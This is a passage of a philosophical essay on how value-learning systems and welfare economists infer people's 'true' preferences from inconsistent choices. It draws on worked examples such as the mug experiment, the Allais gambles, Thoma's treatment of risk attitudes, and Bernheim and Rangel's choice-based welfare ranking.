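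The defence that a term can be used neutrally works better for a researcher describing choices than for a machine acting on those descriptions. A historian can list the acts that a medieval bishop considered blasphemous without sharing the bishop's opinions, but a judge who uses the list to punish people is enforcing those opinions. A designer who uses a list of biases to decide which choices the system should discount is like the judge, because the norm behind the list then affects what people get, even if the designer thinks of "bias" as a technical term.

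Correcting a person's choice doesn't always impose the designer's values, because the person may already hold the standard used to correct it. A shopper who adds up her bill wrongly wants the right total, so a machine that corrects her addition applies a standard she holds. But a filmgoer who sits through a boring film because she paid for her ticket may, after thinking it over, still hate waste more than boredom. If so, a system that discounts her choice applies a standard she rejects. Both cases are usually called "bias", so we can't tell from the word whether a designer has made a value judgment.

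### The realist reply

A realist about preferences would say that the wording doesn't matter, because what a person wants is a fact about her mind, as her blood type is a fact about her body. On this view, an assumption about her errors is true or false, and a designer who gets it wrong has made a factual error rather than a moral one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what she wants, but other evidence might.

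In the discussion under his post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong notes that people constantly model real or imagined situations and mark some outcomes in those models as better than others. He takes these marked models as the raw material of preferences and thinks neuroscience could in principle identify them. Two people who behaved identically in every situation could still differ in their models, so his impossibility theorem would no longer apply.

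His test case is Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet either to win money or to flatter him by losing. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, because the more she wins, the less she flatters Bob.

We would normally find out what she wants by watching her at other times, such as by listening to what she tells her friends or seeing how she plays after glimpsing Bob's cards. Armstrong agrees that this works with humans, but only because we already interpret one another through many shared assumptions. Without them, we couldn't rule out a being that wants love but always acts as if it wants money, even though such a being would seem inhuman to us.

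Looking inside Alice's head doesn't settle what she wants either, because the same steps can fit opposite goals. If she is the flatterer, her procedure stores a number based on Bob's manner as "P_win" and calls if it is below a half, apparently because she expects to lose. If we rename the number "P_lose" and change nothing else, she takes Bob's confidence for a bluff, thinks she is unlikely to lose, and calls to win his money. This is the reversed-sign decomposition again.

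In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong answers this by looking at how the number changes. Suppose Bob acts confident and then turns over the winning hand. Alice should lower the number if it stands for her chance of winning against a confident Bob, and raise it if it stands for her chance of losing, so her revision would show which label is right. If the number also rose whenever her own cards improved, it would be even easier to recognise as her estimate of her chance of winning.

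This test assumes that Alice learns in the right direction. Armstrong considers a version of her who plays the word-guessing game Codenames and whose picture of how her teammate thinks gets worse with every round. On that evidence alone, she might be failing on purpose. He thinks we could still conclude that she is trying to win if the faulty picture were part of a larger model that she used whenever she saw or thought about her teammate. More generally, he thinks that when a mind is complicated enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its parts make sense. He supports this with toy programs, not a proof. A critic in the discussion of his earlier post predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data are nowhere near good enough to try this approach on people.

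Even if this could be done, saying what Alice's variables mean would still take a normative assumption. But a scientist who decides that a number in Alice's head is an estimate of winning has not taken a position on whether winning is good for her, or whether she should prefer Bob to money. The scientist is deciding what the number means, much as a translator decides what a word means. So the realist is right that this normative assumption is not a value judgment.

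But Alice is also an easy case because the example gives her only one goal. Suppose she wants both the money and Bob, calls, and later wishes she had folded. Even a perfect readout of her brain, showing how strong each motive was and when, would not show which one a machine should count as her preference.

Sotala's proposal runs into this problem. He defines human values as mental representations that carry a positive or negative feeling, and he draws on evidence that wanting something and liking it are separate brain processes, which experimenters can suppress separately. He therefore has to choose between them, and he chooses liking because his intuition is that "the values that are truly important for us" involve it. Wanting without liking seems to him closer to an undesired compulsion. He stresses that this is a preliminary conjecture. If the smoker still craves cigarettes but no longer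 enjoys them, an assistant that followed his choice would hide them from her, while one that tracked wanting would buy them for her.

His intuition fits the smoker but not a novelist who hates writing every page and would be appalled if a machine relieved her of the work. No discovery about the two processes would show that he had picked the wrong one. The critic of Armstrong's post points out that if I imagine your situation, my brain contains a model of your likes and dislikes. Leaving those out of my values is a matter of accuracy, because they aren't mine. But the critic also asks how far reflexes embody values. Armstrong replies that he doesn't currently see them as values, although he would count a person's attitude towards her own reflexes. That reply favours her reflective side over her impulsive one, which is what was in dispute about the smoker.

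### Which mistakes need a value judgment

Designers can therefore correct some mistakes by relying only on the person's own aims. These mistakes include false beliefs that ordinary evidence can expose, slips in reasoning, and choices swayed by something the person herself considers irrelevant. The designer still assumes that people's own aims are the ones to serve, but anyone who builds a value learner has already openly accepted this assumption.

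The designer makes a value judgment when he or she settles a conflict that the person has not settled, decides how much information and reflection her "real" preferences should be based on, or overrules a choice that she would stand by. The same assumption can describe one person accurately and be a value judgment about another. For example, "a compulsion accounts for 70 per cent of her evenings" may be a fair description of a smoker who has thought it over and wants to quit. If the smoker is torn, a designer who assumes this is favouring her wish to quit over her wish to smoke.

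So the third premise covers too few assumptions for the objection to apply to everything a value learner infers. But it does cover many assumptions about addiction, diet, money and religion, where people often have conflicting desires or disagree with one another. A designer can't avoid these matters by using plain noisy rationality with a single β. If a man fasts on one day a year and a shopper gets one bill a year wrong, such a model will treat both as random error unless the designer has included the religious calendar among the factors that values can depend on.

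## What economists learned from trying to remove error from preference

Welfare economists met this problem before AI researchers did. They judge policies by how well off people are as a result, and they traditionally took people's choices as evidence of what those people want. That works only if people choose consistently, and experiments have repeatedly found that they don't. Many economists responded by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes. They proposed to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without those mistakes, and to judge policies by those preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it rests on a false picture of the mind.

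The best-known purifiers are the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their 2008 book *Nudge* recommends arranging options so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and they think many actual choices differ from it. A parent who rations a two-year-old's chocolate openly overrules the child, who isn't mistaken about liking chocolate. Thaler and Sunstein don't want to treat adults that way. Like Russell, they hope to serve people's values without adding any of their own.

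### Mugs, snacks and lotteries

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned students to groups. Students in one group chose between a coffee mug and each of a range of sums of money. Students in another group were given the mug and said at which of the same sums they would sell it back. Everyone would leave with either a mug or some money, so both groups faced the same alternatives, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation is that only the sellers thought of themselves as losing a mug, and people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion.

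Random assignment makes it unlikely that the sellers simply liked mugs more, and hardly anyone would say that already owning a mug is a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. So at least one group's valuation is wrong, though the experiment doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, because each student gave only one answer. The data also don't show which valuation is wrong. Sellers may overvalue their mugs because they hate to part with them, or choosers may undervalue a mug until they imagine it as theirs. Suppose an assistant acts for a student who owns a mug, and somebody offers $5 for it. If the sellers' valuation is the error, the assistant should accept. If the choosers' valuation is the error, it should refuse, and it should also buy a mug at $5 for a student who doesn't have one.

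Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, to arrive a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Some workers chose soon after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungrier. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times of day. They reported in 1998 that workers who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. Either group may have been mistaken about what to order. Being hungry now seems a bad reason to order a Mars bar for next week, but the apple wasn't necessarily the right choice, because workers who had just eaten may have underestimated how much they would enjoy a Mars bar late in the afternoon.

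The third case is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, given here in the version the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. The first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

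These choices violate expected utility theory, which holds that a rational person ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of x. Taking the certain $500,000 implies that

1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x < 1.1,

while the choice in the second pair implies that

0.1x > 0.11, so x > 1.1.

No value of x satisfies both. The theory requires you to change one of your choices, but it doesn't specify which.

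Savage, who defended the theory, made the inconsistent choices himself. He then imagined that 100 numbered lottery tickets decided the prizes. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the first 11 matter. If one of those is drawn, both choices are between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he changed his second choice and concluded that he had "corrected an error". Infante and colleagues don't object to the change, but they point out that he made it by letting a third inclination overrule one of the other two. Someone who trusted the second choice more than Savage did could have reversed the first instead, and some decision theorists think neither needs correcting.

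Infante and colleagues contrast these cases with energy markets where competing suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices. When the tariffs are complicated, consumers often fail to choose the cheapest. Almost anyone would call this a mistake, because the prices rank the offers whatever the consumer's tastes are. Apples and Mars bars have no such independent ranking. A designer who tests a method of correcting errors on energy bills may therefore get excellent results but learn very little about how it will affect choices between foods.

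### The inner rational agent

Thaler and Sunstein's argument starts with a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever the director displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't give people what they would have chosen anyway. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should pick the arrangement that would make the customers best off. If that means satisfying the preferences they would have without errors, those preferences can't depend on the display, or she couldn't use them to choose one. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume this independence without defending it.

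Infante and colleagues test the assumption with two imaginary customers. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. He knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't work out which is better overall unless there is a correct rate of exchange between health and pleasure, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there always is one. If there isn't, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

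A purifier could insist that a rational person must rank all the options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues reply that a ranking an imaginary person had to make up can't be Joe's real preference.

They also question whether Joe's preferences are inconsistent at all. He may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back" one day, and between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back" on another. His preferences conflict only if we count the cake at the front and the cake at the back as the same thing. Counting them as the same seems reasonable, but it is the sort of judgment Armstrong means when he calls rationality a theory about what shouldn't matter.

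Infante and colleagues conclude that purifiers treat each person as a rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices. Few economists would endorse this description. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, explains that "inner agent" means only an assumed capacity to form preferences that don't vary with context, by reasoning without error.

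They think psychology gives us no reason to believe in this capacity. Kahneman's popular account of the mind distinguishes the fast, automatic System 1 from the slow, reflective System 2. System 2 evolved later, and its main function may be to deal with difficulties that System 1 runs into, so we shouldn't assume that it could serve as the inner agent and produce a full set of preferences alone. A better explanation of Joe's choices is that the display directs his attention, which affects how much weight he gives to taste and health. This explains his choice of cake and his choice of fruit equally well, and calling one of these patterns of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

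A purifier can accept this and still believe that Joe makes mistakes. The same physiology explains both a fever and a normal temperature, but only the fever is a symptom of illness. The criticism does establish that an account of how Joe chooses doesn't include a standard for which of his choices are errors, so the purifier has to get that standard from somewhere else.

### Purification without an inner agent

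Hausman agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent but denies that purifiers need one. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) describes Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for it, but sometimes goes on sugar binges and regrets them immediately afterwards. Hausman thinks we can infer that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, and most of us would draw the same conclusion about a friend.

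In response, Infante and colleagues change the example and drop the word "binges". Their Joe cares about his health and his looks, but also about life's small pleasures, and he thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he isn't hungry and looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets having eaten cake. In the cafeteria, he would have regretted just as much not bringing enough money to buy it. If we asked him which of these moods represents his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was.

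Hausman and his critics may both be right, about different people. A woman who says while eating cake that she wishes she weren't, and still thinks so afterwards, has a settled view that a purifier can act on. Joe has no settled view. To find out which of them a user is more like, a designer would need to know what the user thinks in several contexts, including the tempting one, because regret expressed only in front of the mirror doesn't show that the view is settled.

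Hausman also suggests experiments that present people with the alternatives in an unbiased way. Infante and colleagues respond by pointing to preference reversal. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one when they compare the two directly but name a higher price for the other when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously biased. In chatbot training, raters who compare two answers might likewise favour a different one from raters who score each answer alone. Designers would have no better reason to treat one ranking as the raters' real preference than the other.

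Beck defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which means forming attitudes by the right process, from structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together. Suppose a billionaire offers to pay you for believing that p is true, that p implies q, and that q is false. If the money would save humanity, good reasoning might lead you to accept, but your beliefs would still be inconsistent. For Beck, purified preferences are those a person would have if her attitudes were structurally rational. They don't have to come from any process in her head, so the purifier no longer needs to assume an inner agent.

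Beck's proposal answers the psychological objection, but structural rationality doesn't determine which preferences to give up. A student would be consistent if she valued the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12, as long as the value didn't depend on whether she owned it. Similarly, in the Allais gambles, x could be 1.05 or 1.2. Beck says his account faces challenges, and thinks it can make progress on them by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for people, rather than as what their good consists in. But we would then need to decide which valuation is better evidence, and consistency doesn't determine that either.

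Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sets a less demanding standard than SuperReasoner's. He bases welfare on informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgment about their options, rather than on their actual preferences or those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. His conditions concern how well informed and consistent the preferences are, not the process that produced them, so he too can do without an inner agent. He argues that satisfying such preferences tends to make people better off. Inconsistent preferences can make people worse off, since somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is vulnerable to a money pump.

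Better information would help the energy customers, but it would do little for the students, who knew what a mug was, or for the workers, who knew what a Mars bar tasted like. People can also avoid money pumps without having consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues describe a person who refuses every exchange, whatever she owns. Nobody can make her poorer through a series of trades, but no single ranking of goods explains her behaviour, which is an extreme version of what the mug sellers did.

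Fumagalli also allows that how much information a preference requires can vary with the person and the choice. This seems sensible, but somebody has to set the amount in each case, and in a value learner that would be the designer. When a person's choices between two options vary with irrelevant conditions, Fumagalli can appeal to the economists Bernheim and Rangel, whose approach leaves the options unranked unless one of the choices was a demonstrable mistake.

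### Correcting a patient's attitude to risk

The most explicit attempts to remove error from preferences deal with risk. In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but her answers violate expected utility theory. They proposed that the doctor fit her answers with prospect theory, a model Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose under risk. In this model, people can give losses extra weight and treat a probability p as if it were a different number, w(p).

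The doctor keeps the utilities that the fitted model assigns to the outcomes, but replaces each w(p) with the true probability and removes the extra weight on losses. He then chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility. In value learning terms, prospect theory is the patient's planner and the utilities are her reward function. The doctor keeps her reward function but replaces her planner with one he considers better.

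Infante and colleagues doubt that w(p) represents an error. It would make sense to correct the patient's beliefs about the probabilities if they were false, but people who face the Allais gambles have just been told them. Somebody who has heard that the chance of getting nothing is 1 per cent will say so if asked. Her choices look as though she were using expected utility theory with false beliefs, but this doesn't mean she is reasoning that way.

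In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, Thoma (2023) grants for the sake of argument that prospect theory describes people accurately and that expected utility theory is right about how they should choose. She still objects that the correction imposes an attitude to risk that the patient may not share. Suppose treatment A would give a patient 9 more years for certain, while treatment B would give her an even chance of 20 more years or immediate death. Her survey answers imply that B is as good to her as 8 certain years, so she would choose A. According to the fitted model, she values every year equally but treats an even chance as if it were 0.4, since 0.4 × 20 = 8. Her doctor replaces 0.4 with 0.5, calculates that B is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 years, and gives her B, exposing her to an even chance of immediate death that she would have refused.

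Expected utility theory doesn't require a patient to choose the option with the most expected years of life. Suppose he can have 9 certain years or option B, an even chance of death or 20 years. If death has a utility of 0, 8 years a utility of 0.5, and 20 years a utility of 1, he is indifferent between 8 certain years and B, so he prefers 9 certain years to B. Economists usually take such utilities to mean that later years matter less to a person than earlier ones. Thoma argues that someone could value every year equally but prefer not to take chances.

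Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally and has to choose between 47 cookies for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. He takes the 47, because the gamble is worth only 45 certain cookies to him. His cousin, the Cookie Aficionado, values cookies exactly as he does but takes the gamble, because it is worth 50 certain cookies to her. Thoma thinks neither is irrational. If we made the Cookie Monster gamble because his cousin would, we would respect his love of cookies but not his way of pursuing them, and we couldn't claim that our way was better. Thoma compares this to making somebody take the right-hand road when the left-hand one leads to their destination equally well.

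Much the same may be true of inconsistent choices between snacks. A worker's desires for health and pleasure may be too vague to determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. She could then choose an apple after lunch and a Mars bar in the late afternoon, trading them off differently each time, without making a mistake. Even if rationality required her to settle on one trade-off, an outsider couldn't tell from her desires which it should be.

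A defender of the doctor could say that the patient, unlike the Cookie Monster, violates expected utility theory, so she must have made a mistake. Suppose she finds 8 certain years exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of 20 years, but prefers a 25 per cent chance of 20 years to a 50 per cent chance of 8, with immediate death otherwise in each gamble. Under the theory, halving the chances on both sides of the first comparison should leave her indifferent, so at least one of her answers has to change.

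Thoma replies that this doesn't make all of the patient's caution a mistake, and prefers to find the version of expected utility theory that most closely fits a person's choices. If 8 years has a utility of 0.49 and 9 years has a utility of 0.54, the theory ranks a 25 per cent chance of 20 years above a 50 per cent chance of 8, as the patient does, because 0.25 is more than 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. It also ranks treatment A above B, because 0.54 is more than 0.5. The only change is that the patient now slightly prefers B to 8 certain years, where before she was indifferent. This makes her consistent without exposing her to a risk she would have refused.

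Thoma also questions whether the fitted utilities measure what people value. Two investors might make the same choices even though one cares only about how much money she ends up with and the other also cares about her chance of avoiding any loss. The same prospect theory model would fit both, and correcting their choices might help the first investor but would ignore something the second cares about. In at least two studies, the utilities from prospect theory agreed with people's direct judgments of how strongly they preferred the outcomes, which gives the doctor some support. Thoma finds this encouraging but limited, since one of the studies used only two-outcome gambles in which people couldn't lose money.

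Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial. They sometimes defend their method as the best available when somebody has to decide from "quick and dirty data". Infante and colleagues don't object to purification on those terms, and call it regularisation. If an economist's model requires every job-seeker to have one home and somebody has two, the economist picks one without claiming to have discovered where the person really lives. Similarly, a doctor could fit a patient's answers to a convenient model without claiming to have found the patient's real preferences.

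Beck objects that preferences altered to suit the planner are poor evidence of what is good for the person. The term "regularisation" is a more honest description of what the doctor does, but the patient would still receive treatment B.

### Values that economists could take for granted

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should state the values behind their judgments of welfare. They define a context as the features of a situation that influence a person's choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to that person's welfare. They then set out values that connect what a person chooses to what is good for her.

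Normative individualism bases a person's welfare on her own choices. One option can be better for her than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if she would do so in all of them. Under normative context-independence, what is better for her doesn't change with the context. Under consumer sovereignty, whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

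A student might refuse $5 for her mug but prefer the $5 if she didn't own the mug. According to consumer sovereignty, the mug is better for her while she owns it and the money is better while she doesn't. This contradicts normative context-independence, which requires one of them to be better for her in both situations. Normative individualism doesn't settle which, because she would choose each of them in one context. The three values would agree if her choices never varied with context, so economists who assumed consistent choices could hold all three without noticing that they might have to choose between them.

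Thaler and Sunstein give up consumer sovereignty to keep context-independence. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev doubt that this preserves normative individualism, because it imposes consistency on people whose own choices aren't consistent. To keep individualism, they propose weakening sovereignty to what they call consumer autonomy. We can then take a choice to show what is better for a person only if she knows about the irrelevant influences on it. Knowing about them isn't always enough, since an addict may understand exactly what triggers his cravings and still be unable to resist them. Their proposal suggests telling Joe about the display instead of trying to calculate what he would choose without it.

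Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the economist still has to decide which influences are irrelevant. In one of their examples, a politician's team artificially increases his visibility on social media. The economist thinks this should matter to a voter because it shows that the politician is untrustworthy, but the voter may regard it as normal campaigning. Stating the values makes such disagreements easier to see but doesn't resolve them.

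### How far the lesson applies to value learners

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify the right reward function. The economists' dispute raises the possibility that for some of a person's choices, no right reward function exists. A reward function that assigns a number to every outcome ranks every pair, including the cake and the fruit. If Joe has no settled preference between them, any such function describes him as more decided than he is.

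Making the machine uncertain about the mug's value doesn't solve this. Suppose it puts even odds on the mug being worth $3.12 or $7.12 to a student, and maximises expected value. It will act as though the mug were worth $5.12, refusing an offer of $5 but accepting $5.50. This would be a reasonable compromise if one of the two figures were correct. If neither is, the machine is treating the student's lack of a definite preference as missing information, which no further observation of her could supply.

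A value learner could still do better than the economists in some ways. The mug experiment compared different students, while an assistant could observe the same person as an owner and as a buyer, or both hungry and full. This would help it find the settled views that a purifier can act on. It could also ask people to reconsider choices that conflict, as Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker recommend doing whenever the person can be interviewed.

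Much of the economists' argument also concerns paternalism towards people who never asked for help, and Thoma's conclusions are aimed at readers who want to avoid such paternalism. A smoker who installs an assistant to help her quit has asked it to overrule her when she wants to smoke in the evening, so deferring to her then would ignore her request. But she hasn't asked it to make her less cautious with her savings.

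Sugden recommends that economists stop reconstructing preferences and judge institutions by the opportunities they give people. An assistant could follow that advice by offering Joe both the cake and the fruit, though it would have to mention one first, and the order could influence his choice. A machine that treats unconscious patients couldn't follow it in the same way, because those patients can't choose.

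## Can the assumptions be minimal?

A designer who wants to avoid taking sides in the economists' disagreement could try assuming less. Any detailed theory of human error makes many claims about people, and somebody will dispute some of them. The designer would still be choosing the weaker assumptions, but if nobody's view of how to live depended on them, that choice would carry no contestable values. Russell's minimal rationality, the assumption that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, is an attempt at this.

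Assumptions can be minimal in three senses: they can be logically weak, meaning that they rule out few possibilities, they can be few in number, or they can be the ones that the fewest people dispute. An assumption can easily be minimal in only one of these senses. "Somebody would be better off without their religion" rules out almost nothing, because one such person is enough to make it true, yet plenty of people would reject it. "No tourist who walks in front of a London bus while looking the wrong way wanted to be hit" is much stronger, because it covers every such tourist there will ever be, but hardly anyone would dispute it. Counting assumptions is the least revealing test, because any two can be joined with "and" to make one.

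The objection is about contestable values, so the reply must rest on assumptions that few people dispute. Making an assumption logically weaker helps a little, because anyone who accepts the original must, to be consistent, accept the weaker version too. But many people may still reject the weaker version, and a machine can infer less from it.

### One theory of error for everyone

Noisy rationality is minimal in its number of parameters, but logically it is a very strong assumption. The designer has to choose only one number, β, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the model explains human behaviour on various data sets better than the approach it mostly replaced. But the model also assumes that, for every person and every kind of choice, the odds of picking one option over another depend only on the difference in value between them.

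It also makes the result depend on how the designer counts the options. With two options, smoking and abstaining, the formula gives smoking a value of +1.39 to the woman who smokes on 80 per cent of evenings. Suppose that her shop sells nine brands, which she likes equally, and that the designer lists each brand as a separate option. A woman who didn't care either way would now smoke on nine evenings out of ten. The real one smokes on only eight, so the formula implies that she would rather not. If V is the value of any brand compared with abstaining, and β is still 1, then

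9 exp(V) / (9 exp(V) + 1) = 0.8, so V = ln(4/9) = −0.81.

If the designer lists the brands separately, the assistant will now hide the cigarettes, even though the designer isn't expressing a view about tobacco. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem and usually deal with it by grouping similar options. Someone then has to decide which options are similar enough to group.

A designer could drop the formula and assume only that each person's choices follow a consistent ranking. Many people's choices violate this, as the economists found. Even consistent choices leave much about people's utilities undetermined. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) ask whether an economist who knows people's past choices but not their utilities can tell if a division of goods is efficient, meaning that no change would help one person without harming another. They show that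 a division is efficient for some utilities consistent with those choices exactly when it is efficient under a certain incomplete ranking. They derive that ranking from the choices and from convexity, roughly the idea that people like a mixture at least as much as the extremes.

Consistent choices also don't show whether a person prefers the options she takes or the ones she rejects. Someone who always took the option she liked least would be perfectly consistent, so the designer must also assume that people try to choose what they want.

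Machine-learning researchers hoped to learn the theory of error from data instead of writing it themselves. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann identify two assumptions in such work. One is that a person's planner is close to noisy rationality in a large space of possible planners. The other is that the system can learn about planners from examples where researchers already know what the person wanted.

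A system that starts close to noisy rationality will infer that the smoker likes smoking. The compulsion model fits her evening behavior no better, so the data give the system no reason to change its starting assumption.

Training on known examples looks more promising. Researchers could pay people for points in a game, assume that they want the money, and learn what mistakes they make. But to apply the result to the smoker, the researchers would have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes about cigarettes as about points, and someone with a craving might play the game perfectly.

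Language models have since provided another way to learn about error. Horter and colleagues used one to estimate how likely a rating was to reflect a cognitive bias, drawing on what the model had learned from a great deal of human writing. A theory of error that comes from many writers is less personal than one researcher's, but it still makes strong assumptions, because it contains detailed opinions about what counts as a mistake. Its appeal depends on how many people hold those opinions.

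### Better than chance

Noisy rationality implies the much weaker claim that a person's choices serve what she wants better than random choices would. It is hard to think of anyone who would deny this about people in general. Unlike simplicity, this claim also rules out the decomposition in which both signs are reversed and a person systematically pursues the opposite of what she wants, because her choices would then serve her worse than random ones.

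Whether the assumption says anything about the smoker depends on how widely we apply it. Suppose it holds for each of her choices separately, including the choice whether to smoke. Let S be the value of smoking to her and A the value of abstaining. Her habits give her 0.8S + 0.2A on an average evening, while flipping a coin would give her 0.5S + 0.5A. She does better than the coin only if

0.3 (S − A) > 0,

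which means that she prefers smoking. This rules out the compulsion reading, on which smoking is worth −0.69 to her. If that reading were right, a coin would serve her better, because she would smoke on half of all evenings instead of 80 per cent of them.

When there are two options, the assumption implies that people prefer whichever one they choose more than half the time. Though modestly worded, it rules out anyone smoking on most evenings while preferring not to, so a designer who adopts it denies that a common form of addiction exists.

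Suppose instead that the assumption holds only on average over her life. On the compulsion reading, smoking leaves her 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21 worse off each evening than the coin would, or about 76 over a year. If her other decisions, such as how to cross roads and cook dinner, do better than chance by more than 76 a year in total, she does better than chance overall. It would be strange if they didn't, so the assumption doesn't rule out the compulsion reading.

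The assumption also allows the reading on which she enjoys smoking, and the assistant can't use it to choose between the two. It allows much odder readings as well, such as that she detests the piano she plays every evening, or the sister she rings every Sunday, as long as the rest of her life makes up for it.

A designer could choose an assumption in between, such as that people do better than chance except where they are addicted. That would need a list of addictions, and people disagree about whether gambling, video games or work belongs on it. The word "generally" in Russell's version leaves the same question open. Nearly everyone accepts that people generally do better than chance, but they can agree only because the claim doesn't specify where. Once a designer specifies where, the assumption contains a judgment about addiction.

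It is also unclear what "chance" means, because it depends on how the designer lists the options. If the designer lists nine brands of cigarettes and the option of abstaining, a random chooser smokes on 90 per cent of evenings. The woman smokes on 80 per cent, so she beats chance even on the compulsion reading, and even if we apply the assumption to each choice.

### Several kinds of evidence

Perhaps the trouble comes from relying on a single record of behaviour. A system could combine what the smoker does with what she says, which suggestions she approves of and how she feels the next day, so that less depends on any one assumption. The arithmetic can look encouraging. Suppose three sources each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about whether she would rather smoke, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is

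0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

However, the figure of 70 per cent assumes that each source does better than chance on this question, and the smoker's case puts that in doubt. The errors may not be independent either. If she thinks she ought to say she wants to stop, and so says it to both her doctor and her assistant, the second statement adds little to the first. If all three sources always make the same errors, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as any one of them.

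Her sources may also conflict without any of them being wrong. Suppose that in the morning she wants to quit smoking, and in the evening she wants to smoke. A designer who goes by the majority of sources will conclude that she wants to quit if they use two morning questionnaires and one evening log, but that she wants to smoke if they use one questionnaire and two logs. The designer could weight the sources instead of counting them, but would then have to decide how much weight to give her morning wishes.

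Combining evidence therefore replaces one strong assumption with several weaker ones. This increases the number of assumptions, but the exchange is often worth making. The shopper who paid £58 for goods costing £48 looks generous if we have only the payment. A copy of the receipt and her remark that she was trying to pay what she owed make an arithmetical error far more likely. Extra sources can't reveal a similar error in the smoker's behaviour if her wishes really do change between evening and morning.

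### Never overruling a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, go further than most to minimize their assumptions. They define welfare by people's choices rather than by the objectives behind them. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an account of the field, presents this as a way to avoid "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's underlying objectives.

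"Never" covers every condition in which the person might choose. Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a set of options and what other economists call a frame. A frame is an influence that the analyst considers irrelevant, such as which option is the default, and is similar in this way to Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's contexts.

The figures from the mug study can illustrate the criterion if we treat them as one person's. A mug is worth $3.12 to her when she doesn't own one and $7.12 when she does. If the alternative is $2, she chooses the mug in either frame, so the mug ranks higher. If it is $8, she chooses the money in either frame, so the money ranks higher. If it is $5, she keeps a mug she owns but takes the money if she doesn't own one, so neither option ranks above the other. The same is true of every sum between $3.12 and $7.12.

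An analyst could discard the owner's frame as an error and value the mug at $3.12, or discard the chooser's frame and value it at $7.12. Either choice gives a usable answer but requires an added judgment about which frame misleads people.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking never contains a cycle, however erratic a person's choices are, so nobody could exploit the ranking to run a money pump. Suppose she picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, but takes the apple when all three are available. The apple ranks above the banana and the banana above the cherry, but the apple and the cherry are unranked because she has chosen each when she could have had the other.

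They also prove that no other ranking can order more pairs of options without overruling a choice. A ranking overrules a choice if it puts another option on the menu clearly above the one she picked in a frame the analyst accepts. A ranking that never put any option above another would also overrule none of her choices and would assume even less, but nobody could use it to decide anything.

"Never" is a strict condition to apply to people who make slips. If someone picks the wrong button once in a hundred times, her chance of making 300 choices without a slip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and one slip is enough to remove the ranking. A noisily rational person has some probability of choosing any option, so a long enough record of her choices would leave no rankings at all under this criterion. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by applying the criterion to what the person is willing to choose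 according to a theory of behaviour, which needn't match every entry in a log. But this requires a theory that identifies which entries were slips.

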